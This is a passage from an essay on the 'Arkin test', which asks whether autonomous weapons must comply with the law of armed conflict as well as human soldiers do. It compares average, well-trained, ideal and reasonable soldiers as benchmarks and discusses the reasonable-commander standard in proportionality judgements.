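# The Arkin Test: Can Human Conduct in War Serve as a Benchmark for Machines?

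## What the Arkin test says and where it came from

The Arkin test is a proposed standard for deciding when armed forces may use autonomous weapons. A machine passes if it complies with the law of armed conflict at least as reliably as humans would in similar circumstances. George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, named the test after Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had argued that robots could one day behave better in battle than soldiers.

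Once switched on, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human action. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, quotes a US Department of Defense definition to this effect. A drone that patrols a road, picks out vehicles and fires on them with nobody approving each shot meets this definition, but one whose pilot watches a video feed and fires the missile does not. Many countries backed a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, but according to *Warfare* (2026) the idea never won unanimous support, and any use must still comply with the law of armed conflict. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a defence organisation must also review the legality of each new weapon before using it. Reviewers need a standard for how much compliance is enough, and the Arkin test offers one.

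Three rules of the law matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire on a tank in a field, but not on a farmer driving a tractor there. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. If a commander can destroy one enemy supply truck only by bringing down the occupied apartment block next to it, the commander must hold fire, even though the truck is a lawful target. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Before bombing a warehouse, attackers might watch it for a day to confirm that it holds weapons, then strike at night when the workers have gone home.

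Lucas himself reads proportionality more widely than this. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013), a paper on robot submarines that Lucas co-wrote, includes under proportionality an "economy of force", the duty to use only as much lethal force as the mission needs. A battery that fires ten shells into an empty desert outpost when one would do breaks that duty without harming any civilian. Whether such a case is a violation matters mainly when somebody has to count violations.

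### Arkin's hypothesis

In 2006 Arkin proposed a project on lethal robots to the US Army Research Office. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* gives the terms as $300,000 over three years, with the first year for surveying military people, roboticists and policy makers, the second for designing the system, and the third for building and testing a proof of concept. Arkin called it "a hard sell". The sum was far below any of his earlier Defense Department grants, and he suggested that this might reflect the department's enthusiasm for the subject. The work led to a 117-page technical report with a design for control software that would keep a robot's use of force within the law. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) excerpts the report. Arkin described these first steps as "very preliminary".

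Arkin published *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* in 2009. The publisher's page for the book quotes his hypothesis as he gave it to *The New York Times* in November 2008: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can." Arkin gives six reasons to support it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), three of them about what a robot would lack.

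A robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed has a strong motive to shoot first. A robot can wait, and its commander can accept losing it if the figure turns out to be hostile. Designers can also leave out fear, anger and frustration. Arkin adds another human failing, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to the pattern they already expect and ignore whatever contradicts it. He names it as a likely factor in the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also carry better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report violations by anyone it observed, and its presence alone might restrain the soldiers around it.

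The argument from what robots lack is sound, but it covers only the human causes of violations. A machine without anger cannot shoot a prisoner out of anger, but it may commit violations for other reasons, such as a vision system that mistakes a crutch for a rifle. Arkin concedes much of this. His list of "daunting problems" includes building perception software that can tell combatants from noncombatants and translating treaty rules into a form a machine can use. Schieman adds that soldiers who break the law were nearly always able to understand what it required of them, an ability machines have so far generally lacked.

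Arkin drew his evidence about human conduct from the history of atrocities and a 2006 US Army survey of the attitudes of troops in Iraq. He concluded that it seems unrealistic to expect "normal human beings" to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. He could therefore set a standard for robots below ethical perfection, which he did not expect any robot to reach. His stated goal was a class of robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity under comparable circumstances".

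All of this concerns what engineers might be able to build. Arkin was cautious about what an army should be allowed to do with the result. In *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community's Responsibility* (2011), he says he is "not averse" to an outright ban and lists counterarguments that better conduct in battle would not answer, including the danger that robots would make it easier to start a war.

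### Lucas's wordings

Lucas turned the hypothesis into a condition for use. He and Arkin had worked together on Marchant, Allenby and colleagues' *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*. Lucas took from that paper a preference for "soft law", in which the people who develop and use a technology write down the limits they already recognise instead of waiting for a treaty. He introduced the name "Arkin test" in a 2011 article on the industrial challenges of military robotics. *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (Lucas, 2013) lists a modified version of the test as the fifth of eleven precepts.

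Lucas changed Arkin's idea in two ways. First, he dropped the requirement that robots be ethical. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he writes; they need to be safe and reliable, and their programming must conform to the law and to the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when its members may use force. Green, in *Robot Morality*, reports an October 2013 talk in which Lucas answered "no" to whether a machine can have a conscience and "maybe" to whether designers could make a robot comply with the laws of war. Second, he lowered the standard from outperforming soldiers, as Arkin wanted, to equaling them.

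The 2013 article words the requirement in four places, and the wordings differ. The table sets them beside Arkin's goal of 2010.

| Passage | Which humans | What is compared | Circumstances | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's goal | "human soldiers" | "ethical capacity" | "comparable" | none stated |
| Lucas, main text | "human agents" | "behavioral benchmarks" | "similar tasks under similar circumstances" | "demonstrably capable" |
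| Lucas, footnote | "human combatants" | effectiveness in complying with legal limits on force and harm | "similar circumstances" | none stated |
| Lucas, Precept 5 | "human agents" | reliability and consistency in complying with the law and rules of engagement | "similar circumstances" | "can be shown" |
| Lucas, Precept 10 | "human performance" | quantitative benchmarks, fixed in advance | "conditions of anticipated use" | testing |

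Some of the differences are probably accidents of drafting, but they have consequences. "Human agents" is broader than "human combatants" because it includes police and border guards, and Precept 5 does cover law enforcement. The main text requires the tasks to be similar but Precept 5 does not, so a tester following only the precept might compare a patrolling drone with infantry searching houses in the same town. Precept 5 also includes rules of engagement, which vary from one force to another and can be stricter than the law, so the same machine could pass in one army and fail in an ally's.

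Precept 10 is the most demanding of the four. Before testing the machine, testers must establish figures for human performance in the conditions where a force expects to use it. This prevents a developer from running the trials first and then choosing a human standard that makes the machine look good. It also means that somebody must forecast where the weapon will be used and already have data on how people behave there.

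The word "reasonable" appears in none of these wordings, though it does appear in the law. Article 57(4) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Schieman quotes, requires parties fighting at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Lucas compares the machine with human agents and adds no adjective. Read with Precept 10, this most naturally means people as they actually perform, including their lapses. The requirement that a machine match a *reasonable* human was added later to fix the test.

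### From permission to duty

Under the first half of Precept 5, a force may use a machine that matches human compliance. The second half adds that if the machine is expected both to reduce the risk to the force's own people and to comply better than they do, its use is "not merely legally permissible but morally required".

Lucas derives the duty from two of his other precepts. Precept 2 requires those who send people on a lawful and justified mission to give them "every possible minimization of risk". Precept 4 requires them to choose the available means expected to comply most closely with the law. Suppose a unit has to clear a tunnel where both fighters and civilians are sheltering. If a robot would do the job exactly as lawfully as soldiers, the commander may send either. If the robot would keep the soldiers out of danger and lead to fewer unlawful shootings, then on Lucas's view a commander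 who sends soldiers anyway wrongs both the soldiers and the civilians.

If a robot both complies better than soldiers and keeps them out of danger, the inference is hard to resist for anyone who accepts the two premises. Cases with only one of these gains are harder. A robot that only equals soldiers in compliance but keeps them out of danger is permissible under Precept 5, yet Precept 2 taken alone would seem to require its use. If a robot complies better but exposes nearby troops to more danger, Precepts 2 and 4 conflict, and Lucas does not say which takes priority.

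Arkin also sets different standards of evidence for the two claims. A force must be able to show that the machine equals human agents, but it need only promise that the machine will surpass them, which is the claim that creates the duty to use it. An army could therefore be obliged to field a weapon that has only been forecast to outperform humans.

### The test as a schema

The core of the test fits on one line. Machine *m* passes if

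V(*m*, C) ≤ V(*h*, C)

where V measures violations of the law of armed conflict, *h* is the comparator, meaning the human whose conduct sets the standard, and C is the set of circumstances in which both act. Arkin's hypothesis is the strict version, with < in place of ≤. The duty in Precept 5 needs the strict version plus a second inequality, R(*m*, C) < R(*h*, C), where R is the risk to the force's own people. Set out like this, the test looks like something an engineer could run. But Lucas supplies no value for *h*, C or V, and does not say how sure anyone must be that the inequality holds.

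The result can depend entirely on which humans the machine is compared with. A hypothetical machine that commits ten violations per thousand engagements in a city would pass if the standard is all the troops who have fought there and they average twenty, but fail if it is the best-trained units and they average five. Lucas's phrase "human agents" could mean either group. Other writers of the time had a far higher standard in mind. Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) described an imagined robot that nobody could tell apart from its "morally ideal human counterpart".

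Circumstances matter as much. Lucas's favourite example is a robot submarine on a surveillance mission. In *Automated warfare*, an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine sanctuary, and the robot faces the same dilemma as a human commander would "under otherwise-identical circumstances". Standing orders tell the human to contact headquarters for clearance or else break off, and programmers can give the robot the same instruction fairly easily. The robot then matches the human without making any judgement about law, because the orders leave neither of them such a judgement to make. Brutzman and colleagues add that the sea floor is largely empty of civilians. Passing the test there is easy, and it reveals almost nothing about how a robot would perform on a crowded street. Lucas accepts this limit. In the talk that Green reports, he said that robots could not handle ground fighting like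 that in Afghanistan, and that forces would not use them for it.

For V, Precept 5 refers to complying "reliably and consistently", which suggests both a low rate of violations and little variation, but Lucas defines neither term. Ten unlawful shootings with one victim each would look worse than a single massacre if the tester counts incidents, but the massacre could look worse if the tester counts deaths. V also leaves out lawful harm, so a machine could pass even if it killed more civilians than human soldiers would while staying within the limits of proportionality, although Arkin started the project to save noncombatant lives.

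The test also leaves the standard of proof open, since "demonstrably" and "can be shown" specify neither a number of trials nor a level of confidence. If a weapon commits no violations in a hundred independent trials, its true violation rate could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be nearly three in a hundred, which may well be worse than the human rate. Arkin later returned to this problem with Wagner and colleagues in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which describes a method for characterising a weapon's legal and ethical readiness. Lucas left the matter to federal procurement officials. His last precept obliges them to attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts and to write the relevant human benchmarks into their contracts alongside the other technical specifications.

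## Which human the machine is compared with

Lucas asks a machine to match "human agents" but does not say which ones. Soldiers differ, and the same soldier performs differently when rested than when exhausted, so someone has to choose whose conduct sets the standard. Four comparators appear in the debate: the average soldier, the well-trained professional, the soldier who always obeys the law, and the reasonable soldier. Writers rarely say which one they mean, and they disagree partly because some are picturing a frightened recruit and others a conscientious officer.

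### The average soldier

Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they are, asking, in Schieman's words, for "mere improvement" on the present state of affairs. The fullest legal defence of this comparison comes from Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argued that machines will eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than real soldiers do. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he specified that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

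The standard a machine must meet depends on how well real soldiers perform, and Heller collects considerable evidence that they perform badly. US infantry must hit 23 of 40 targets to qualify at the lowest grade. When the Army put 2,000 soldiers through a simulation approximating combat, a quarter scored below 23, and only 7 per cent reached the 36 hits required of an expert. Those soldiers were not exhausted, and performance on tasks involving decisions and short-term memory falls by about 25 per cent for each day without sleep. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. In one study, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to fire at a target wrongly, and a later study found an increase of 33 per cent. High anxiety cut the shooting accuracy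 of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. It also nearly doubled the errors police officers made when deciding whether to shoot, so that they shot almost one in five surrendering suspects.

These results come mostly from simulations and laboratories. They measure how well people shoot, or how far their performance drops under strain, not how often they break the rules. A soldier who misses a tank in an empty desert has broken no rule. Heller answers that to protect civilians, a soldier must be able to hit a combatant without hitting a civilian, as well as tell the two apart. That is true in a market, where civilians are close by, but accuracy matters much less for this purpose in a desert. Several of the studies also deliberately put people in terrible conditions, and a cadet who has gone days without sleep does not represent the average soldier. The evidence supports the claim that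 ordinary soldiers fall well short of an ideal, but it does not provide a figure that a tester could use in the Arkin test.

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, concede that nobody has systematically compared how well humans and machines comply with the law, and they set out how researchers might begin. For each legal rule, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, assess how well machines perform them now, and project how machines will improve. They would then assess human soldiers on the same tasks, ask whether training could improve the soldiers' performance, and identify the situations in which humans or machines do better.

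One of their examples is a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, an attacker must tell a vehicle from a gun emplacement, a truck from a tank, a civilian truck from a military one, and building supplies from ammunition. In a harder case, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise ordinary clothing, notice the absence of any military sign, see that the women are cutting grass and not digging a position, and tell a sickle from a rifle.

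People can fail at any of these steps. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to identify what they see as the enemy, and friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Trabucco and Heller cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to think that an object in someone else's hand was a gun. Trabucco and Heller conclude only that machines might eventually do better in some situations, since nobody has yet scored people or machines on the full list.

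The argument for using the average soldier is that a machine would replace real soldiers, so the number of its victims should be compared with the number of theirs. Heller asks what moral argument remains against a weapon whose unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers. But common misconduct lowers the standard. If troops in some war often fire on men who are trying to surrender, a machine that does so slightly less often will pass. An army that neglects discipline also makes the test easier for its own machines, so a weapon that passes in a brutal army could fail in a more careful one. It is also unclear which soldiers the average should include, because a figure for the whole army would count cooks and clerks who never have to decide whether to shoot.

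### The well-trained professional

An army whose soldiers perform badly can try to improve them instead of replacing them with machines. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes autonomous weapons, wants the money spent on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails and on better training, monitoring and accountability. On this view, the machine should be compared with a soldier whom a competent army has prepared properly. That standard is higher than the conduct of the average soldier, and an army can't lower it by letting its own discipline slip.

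Heller thinks Sharkey expects too much of training. The US Army has looked at teaching soldiers to consider the opposite of a decision they are about to make, or to view it as an outsider would. Its review found that such methods need time, which soldiers in combat may not have. Telling people about their biases or urging them to take more care does not reliably help. Warning them that they will answer for their decisions reduces the bias somewhat but does not remove it.

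Experience does not seem to protect people from bias or the effects of stress. In one study, naval officers trained in air defence worked through six 18-minute scenarios in a realistic simulation, judging which approaching aircraft were threats. The experienced officers showed the same biases as the novices. Other researchers subjected Army Rangers and Navy SEALs to sleep loss, extreme weather, hard exertion and verbal abuse, which impaired their thinking more than alcohol intoxication does.

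This is good evidence about perception and judgement under stress, but it is less relevant to abuses that soldiers choose to commit. Heller also reports that angry American soldiers were more likely than others to kick and hit noncombatants. A strict sergeant who is present can prevent that, even if no course can cure confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Disciplined professionals therefore probably commit fewer violations than the average soldier, with the largest difference in deliberate abuse and the smallest in honest misidentification. None of these studies measures the size of either difference.

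A professional standard also works badly when no professionals are available. Suppose an army has only conscripts with a few weeks of training, and its machine does better than they do but worse than the best regulars elsewhere. Under this standard the army would have to send the conscripts instead of the machine, and more civilians would die. "Well-trained" describes the training soldiers have received rather than how they behave, and what counts as good training will change. Heller expects machines to gain on people in training, because a machine can train without stopping to eat or sleep, and its trainers do not need to recreate the fear of death, which no exercise can do realistically for humans.

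### The soldier who always obeys the law

Heller's main objection to the critics of autonomous weapons is that they compare the machine with a human who does not exist, one who perceives accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision, and does exactly what he or she decides to do. John Williams, a scholar whom Heller cites, calls this figure the "just warrior" and finds it throughout the debate on whether machines can comply with the law.

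Heller's example comes from Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants to ban autonomous weapons. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother looks on. The group argues that a human soldier could sense the mother's fear, see that the children are playing, and so understand that nobody means harm. Heller breaks this into four steps. The soldier must read the mother's expression as fear and not anger, recognise the children's game, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower the weapon in time instead of firing in self-defence. Heller then changes the scenario so that the children are fifteen-year-old boys and the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has just lost a close friend. Each step is now likely to go wrong. In experiments, people often mistook fear for sadness and sadness for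 anger. American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

The charge is fair against anyone who argues from what soldiers *can* do to what they *will* do. Schieman observes that soldiers who break the law nearly always understood it, which shows how far conduct can fall short of ability. That understanding may matter morally, but a test that counts violations doesn't measure it.

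The journal that published the 2023 article ran two replies in May 2025. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that any criticism of these weapons depends on seeing humans in war as "intrinsically, or even mostly good". They object that people wrote the law for other people, flaws included, and that a machine with no conception of the value of life does not fit it, however badly soldiers behave. They in turn accuse Heller of comparing a flawed human with an ideal machine. He supports his confidence in computer vision with a figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in object recognition, taken from a company's own material. Another figure, of nearly 95 per cent for detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

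Both complaints are justified. Human Rights Watch imagined a soldier at his best, and judging a machine by its manufacturer's advertising is no fairer. The reply does not make the ideal soldier a fair standard, though. Schwarz and Renic do not defend that standard, and they doubt that comparing humans and machines side by side is worthwhile.

In the other reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) asks where the figures on human performance would come from. Militaries are secretive, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. A purely human record is also hard to find, because soldiers increasingly use software to help choose targets. Bo cites a press report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, in which a source said that staff normally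 spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If a tester compared a machine with those staff, the human score would already include the software's errors.

Heller accepts that experimenters cannot reproduce combat, but points out that psychologists have still learned a lot about when soldiers are likely to make mistakes. He also notes that testing is limited for soldiers as well as machines, since no training exercise covers everything a soldier will meet. His own rule puts the burden of proof on the state, so a state without usable figures for human soldiers should not deploy its weapon.

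If the benchmark is a perfectly obedient soldier, who never commits a violation, then V(*h*, C) is zero and the machine passes only if it never commits one either. The test then requires machines always to obey the law. That rule may be defensible, but it is no longer based on how humans behave, and no human army could meet it.

A soldier with ordinary eyesight can obey the law perfectly and still kill a civilian by mistake. The law judges an attack on the information available at the time, so if he fires at a man carrying a length of pipe that anyone in his position would have taken for a rocket launcher, he may have broken no rule. A machine with better sensors might make far fewer such mistakes and still fail the test because of a single violation.

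### The reasonable soldier

Courts have long judged conduct against that of a reasonable person, a standard that people can meet but that does not excuse everything they commonly do. A driver is negligent, for example, if they take less care than a reasonable person would. The law of armed conflict has a similar standard, the reasonable commander, so a reasonable soldier is a natural benchmark for a machine. That benchmark is useful only if "reasonable" has a settled meaning, and legal theorists have argued for more than a century about whether it describes what people do or what they ought to do.

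Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, distinguishes statistical from prescriptive views of reasonable care. On a statistical view, it is the care that people commonly take. Scholars often credit this view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 of "a certain average of conduct", although Tobia thinks Holmes meant the average among prudent people. On a prescriptive view, it is the care that people should take. Peter Westen, who defends a view of this kind, objects that "average is not the same as right or appropriate", since society sometimes rightly holds average people to account for their behavior.

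Prescriptive theorists disagree about what makes conduct right. Some base it on virtue or justification, others on maximising welfare. Jaeger (2021) calls the welfare theory's model person the "economic reasonable person", and also distinguishes an average reasonable person from an aspirational one. A third group of theorists, including Tobia, holds that the word "reasonable" combines fact and value.

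The dispute over what "reasonable" means determines whether the Arkin test can use the reasonable soldier as a separate comparator. If it means average, the reasonable soldier is the same as the average soldier, and if it means ideal, the standard moves towards the soldier who never breaks the law. The reasonable soldier is distinct from both only if "reasonable" combines the average and the ideal.

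Tobia ran three experiments to find out how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". The first drew on research by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who had collected judgements of the average and the ideal amount of 20 everyday things, such as the number of calories a person eats in a day. Tobia asked 48 people recruited online what the reasonable amount of each would be. For 17 of the 20 items, the mean answer fell between the average and the ideal. Average and ideal together accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 88 per cent for the average alone and 87 per cent for the ideal alone.

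In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining themselves on a jury, and again both the average and the ideal predicted their answers. The third experiment used 13 quantities modelled on real legal standards. Its participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal delay at 7 and the reasonable delay at 10.

These results count against both pure theories as accounts of ordinary usage. Tobia (2025), in *Reasonableness from an Experimental Jurisprudence Perspective*, again describes a hybrid concept with several inputs, and Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that lay people apply neither a cost-benefit analysis nor a demanding moral criterion. However, none of these experiments tested judgments about killing, and people who accept a compromise between common and ideal practice on trial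 delays may refuse one on shooting prisoners. Ordinary usage also cannot settle what the law should require. On that question, Tobia argues separately from the history of the phrase and from how well the mixed view fits different areas of law.

Other research asks how a reasonable person differs from a rational one. The difference matters for machines because engineers often design them to pursue a goal as effectively as possible, which is close to what economists mean by rational. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked 239 people for three words describing each kind of person. Participants tended to describe rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as fair, honest and kind.

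The researchers then searched more than five billion words of online news for the 100 nouns that most often follow "reasonable" and the 100 that most often follow "rational". Coders who did not know the hypothesis judged that 40 per cent of the nouns after "reasonable" concerned context or other people, as "precaution" does, compared with 4 per cent of those after "rational".

They found the same division in economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and participants expected a reasonable person to give between 7 and 20 per cent more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if they cooperate, 303 of 387 participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 190 expected a rational person to. The choice of word could also change behaviour slightly. Among 1,116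 people, those who first recalled a reasonable action of their own offered $4.28 on average, and those who recalled a rational one offered $3.96. The difference in expectations also appeared in Pakistan, where it was clear among street merchants and villagers who live mainly by barter, but weaker among bank managers.

Participants thought it reasonable, though not kind, to punish a partner who had answered cooperation with betrayal, but they did not think it reasonable to keep exploiting a partner who had cooperated. By this standard, a reasonable soldier may return fire without hesitation and still hold back when an enemy shows signs of giving up.

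Grossmann and colleagues also found that people in a dispute tended to want a rational agent to act for themselves and a reasonable one to act for the other side. By analogy, an army might prefer a weapon that pursues its mission single-mindedly, while civilians near the target would prefer one that behaves like a reasonable soldier. Schieman draws a further difficulty from the same research. If being reasonable depends on social norms, and norms vary between communities, the same legal rule may require different conduct in different places.

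The reasonable soldier is probably the comparator most people would accept, and also the hardest to quantify. Nobody has settled how to weigh the facts about soldiers against the ideal, so whoever sets the benchmark can choose a weight and present the result as "reasonable". Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, makes a similar complaint about civilian courts, where judges have relied on their own intuitions about what is reasonable because they had no data on what lay people think. Arbel proposes to supply the data with simulated lay people, so that a judge who departs from ordinary opinion has to justify it. Military lawyers could do something similar by publishing the average, the ideal and the weight they gave each.

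### One machine against all four

The figures in this example are invented. A force runs checkpoints with ten companies of soldiers, and each company handles 1,000 approaching vehicles in a year. Across the whole force, soldiers unlawfully open fire on 12 vehicles in every 1,000. The rate is 4 in 1,000 for the well-trained companies and 5 in 1,000 for a machine in trials at the same checkpoints.

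The rate for a reasonable soldier has to fall between the average of 12 and the ideal of zero. Tobia's participants placed the reasonable delay before a criminal trial seven-tenths of the way from the average to the ideal, which here gives a rate of 3.6. They put the average period for a shop to accept returned goods at four weeks, the ideal at six and the reasonable period at five, which is halfway and here gives a rate of 6.

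| Comparator | Unlawful shootings per 1,000 vehicles (invented) | Machine at 5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average soldier | 12 | passes |
| Well-trained professional | 4 | fails |
| Soldier who always obeys the law | 0 | fails |
| Reasonable soldier, halfway to the ideal | 6 | passes |
| Reasonable soldier, seven-tenths of the way | 3.6 | fails |

The machine behaves the same way in every row, but its result depends on the human it is compared with. For the reasonable soldier, the result also depends on a weighting taken from refunds or trial delays, which are unrelated to checkpoints.

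Comparing the machine with the average company can also mislead. Suppose nine of the ten companies are well trained, with 4 unlawful shootings each, and the tenth is out of control, with 84. The total is 120, or an average of 12 per company. The machine does much better than this average, and using it at every checkpoint would cut the total to 50. Replacing only the tenth company would cut the total further, to 41, because the machine, at 5 shootings per company, is slightly worse than the other nine. If officers could bring the tenth company up to the standard of the rest, the total would be 40 with no machines at all. A commander therefore needs to know how the machine compares with the particular soldiers it would replace, and whether those soldiers could do better.

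## The reasonable military commander, and how far commanders agree

Military lawyers already judge attacks by the standard of an imagined human, the reasonable military commander. This standard is the closest the law of armed conflict comes to defining Lucas's "human agents". Lawyers need it most when judging proportionality, because the treaty does not say how many civilian deaths are "excessive".

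### How judges apply the standard

A much-used test for whether an attack was disproportionate comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo for almost two years. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, convicted him in 2003 for a campaign of shelling and sniping against the city's people. Under ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a court asks whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

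Suppose an officer orders mortar fire on an enemy gun that stands beside a water tap. The court asks what a reasonably careful commander would have done with the same ten minutes to decide and the same intelligence reports. If a drone video in his files showed families queuing at the tap and he never opened it, the court judges him as if he had seen it. If a family was hiding in a cellar that no patrol or camera had detected, their deaths do not make the attack unlawful.

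According to the ICTY's summary of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the proportionality rule concerns the harm "expected" and the advantage "anticipated", whatever the attack went on to cause. Half the victims of one shelling in Sarajevo were soldiers, but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because excessive civilian casualties were clearly foreseeable when the attackers planned it.

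The judges used a similar standard for distinction. An attacker may fire at a person only if it is reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant. To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, a prosecutor must also prove that the accused acted wilfully and knew the facts that made excessive casualties likely. A tester can ignore the accused's state of mind, because the Arkin test counts unlawful attacks whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime.

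A court can use the formula to judge the forecast of civilian harm, but not to weigh that harm against the military gain. Two officers may study the same reports and both predict that destroying a bridge will kill 40 civilians, but disagree about whether that is excessive, even though both have made reasonable use of their information.

### A range of lawful decisions

Three years before the judgment, a committee that had reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia suggested in its 2000 report to the ICTY prosecutor that the values used in this weighing should be those of the "reasonable military commander". It thought some cases were easy. An air force may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Most cases are harder, because a commander has to compare things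 with no common unit, such as the lives of a family and the capture of a hill.

The committee listed questions that stay open even when everyone accepts the rule. Commanders must still decide how much weight to give harms and gains, which of them to include, and over what period and area to add them up. They must also decide how much danger their own troops should accept to spare civilians. An autonomous weapon makes this last question easier but leaves the others unanswered.

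The committee also thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give civilian harm the same weight relative to military advantage. It doubted that commanders with different doctrine, combat experience or national history would always agree in close cases, but it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. The committee was giving advice, not ruling on a case, and it cited no evidence for these predictions.

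If the committee was right, the standard allows a range of lawful decisions. A court could find it reasonable for one commander to destroy the bridge and for another to spare it. Judges hear evidence about a decision somebody has already made and ask whether it fell outside the range, so they do not have to identify the one correct choice.

A designer is in a different position, because they must decide how the machine will behave at the bridge before anyone knows which bridge it will be. Leaving the close cases unspecified does not avoid the decision, because a machine with no instruction for them will still either fire or hold its fire. The designer needs a particular point within the range, and the law does not supply one. Requiring the machine to do what is reasonable does not help either, because it is disputed whether "reasonable" describes average conduct or ideal conduct.

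### Whether a number can express the standard

Some lawyers think that no designer could find such a point. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note on software that helps commanders choose targets, Dorsey (2025) argues that nobody can settle proportionality beforehand with "absolute arithmetic values". Dorsey describes the reasonable commander as a trained and competent officer who interprets ambiguous information, reasons about the law and revises the assessment as the situation changes. Dorsey regards the difficulty of this task as intentional, given what is at stake.

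Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a figure that the United States and some of its allies have used in approving strikes. If the cutoff is 10, a local commander may approve a strike expected to kill 8 civilians but must refer one expected to kill 12 to a superior. The cutoff is a rule about who must approve a strike, and a strike below it can still be unlawful. Dorsey fears that officers will come to treat the cutoff as the test of whether a strike is lawful. The note cites a press report in which an Israeli operator said that forces could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians.

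According to Dorsey, numbers can also distort judgement in less obvious ways. A commander who first sees a casualty estimate may stay close to it even when later information suggests a different figure, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A commander who repeatedly accepts a computer's recommendation may gradually lose the ability to make the assessment alone.

These are sensible warnings about how people use numbers, but they do not show that proportionality has no numerical content. A commander who approves a strike expected to kill 40 civilians, and refuses an otherwise identical one expected to kill 60, has a limit somewhere between 40 and 60, even if he or she could not name it. Dorsey is right that the limit varies with the target and the circumstances, so no single figure can apply to every attack. But if trained judgement is what protects civilians, trained people given the same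 facts should have roughly similar limits.

### Asking officers and academics for a number

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether commanders agree. They recruited 289 academics who had published on the ethics or law of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 laypeople chosen to resemble the US population. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and 62 per cent had combat experience. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019), gives the study's scenarios and detailed figures.

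Every participant read about a war in which state B has unjustly invaded state A to annex territory. After two weeks of heavy losses, A's army has slowed the invaders but not driven them out. In one scenario, A can strike B's military headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value because it would damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can strike a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses, which would reduce B's air attacks in the area. Both targets are next to densely populated districts, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers told participants that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that they couldn't avoid the problem by proposing a different attack.

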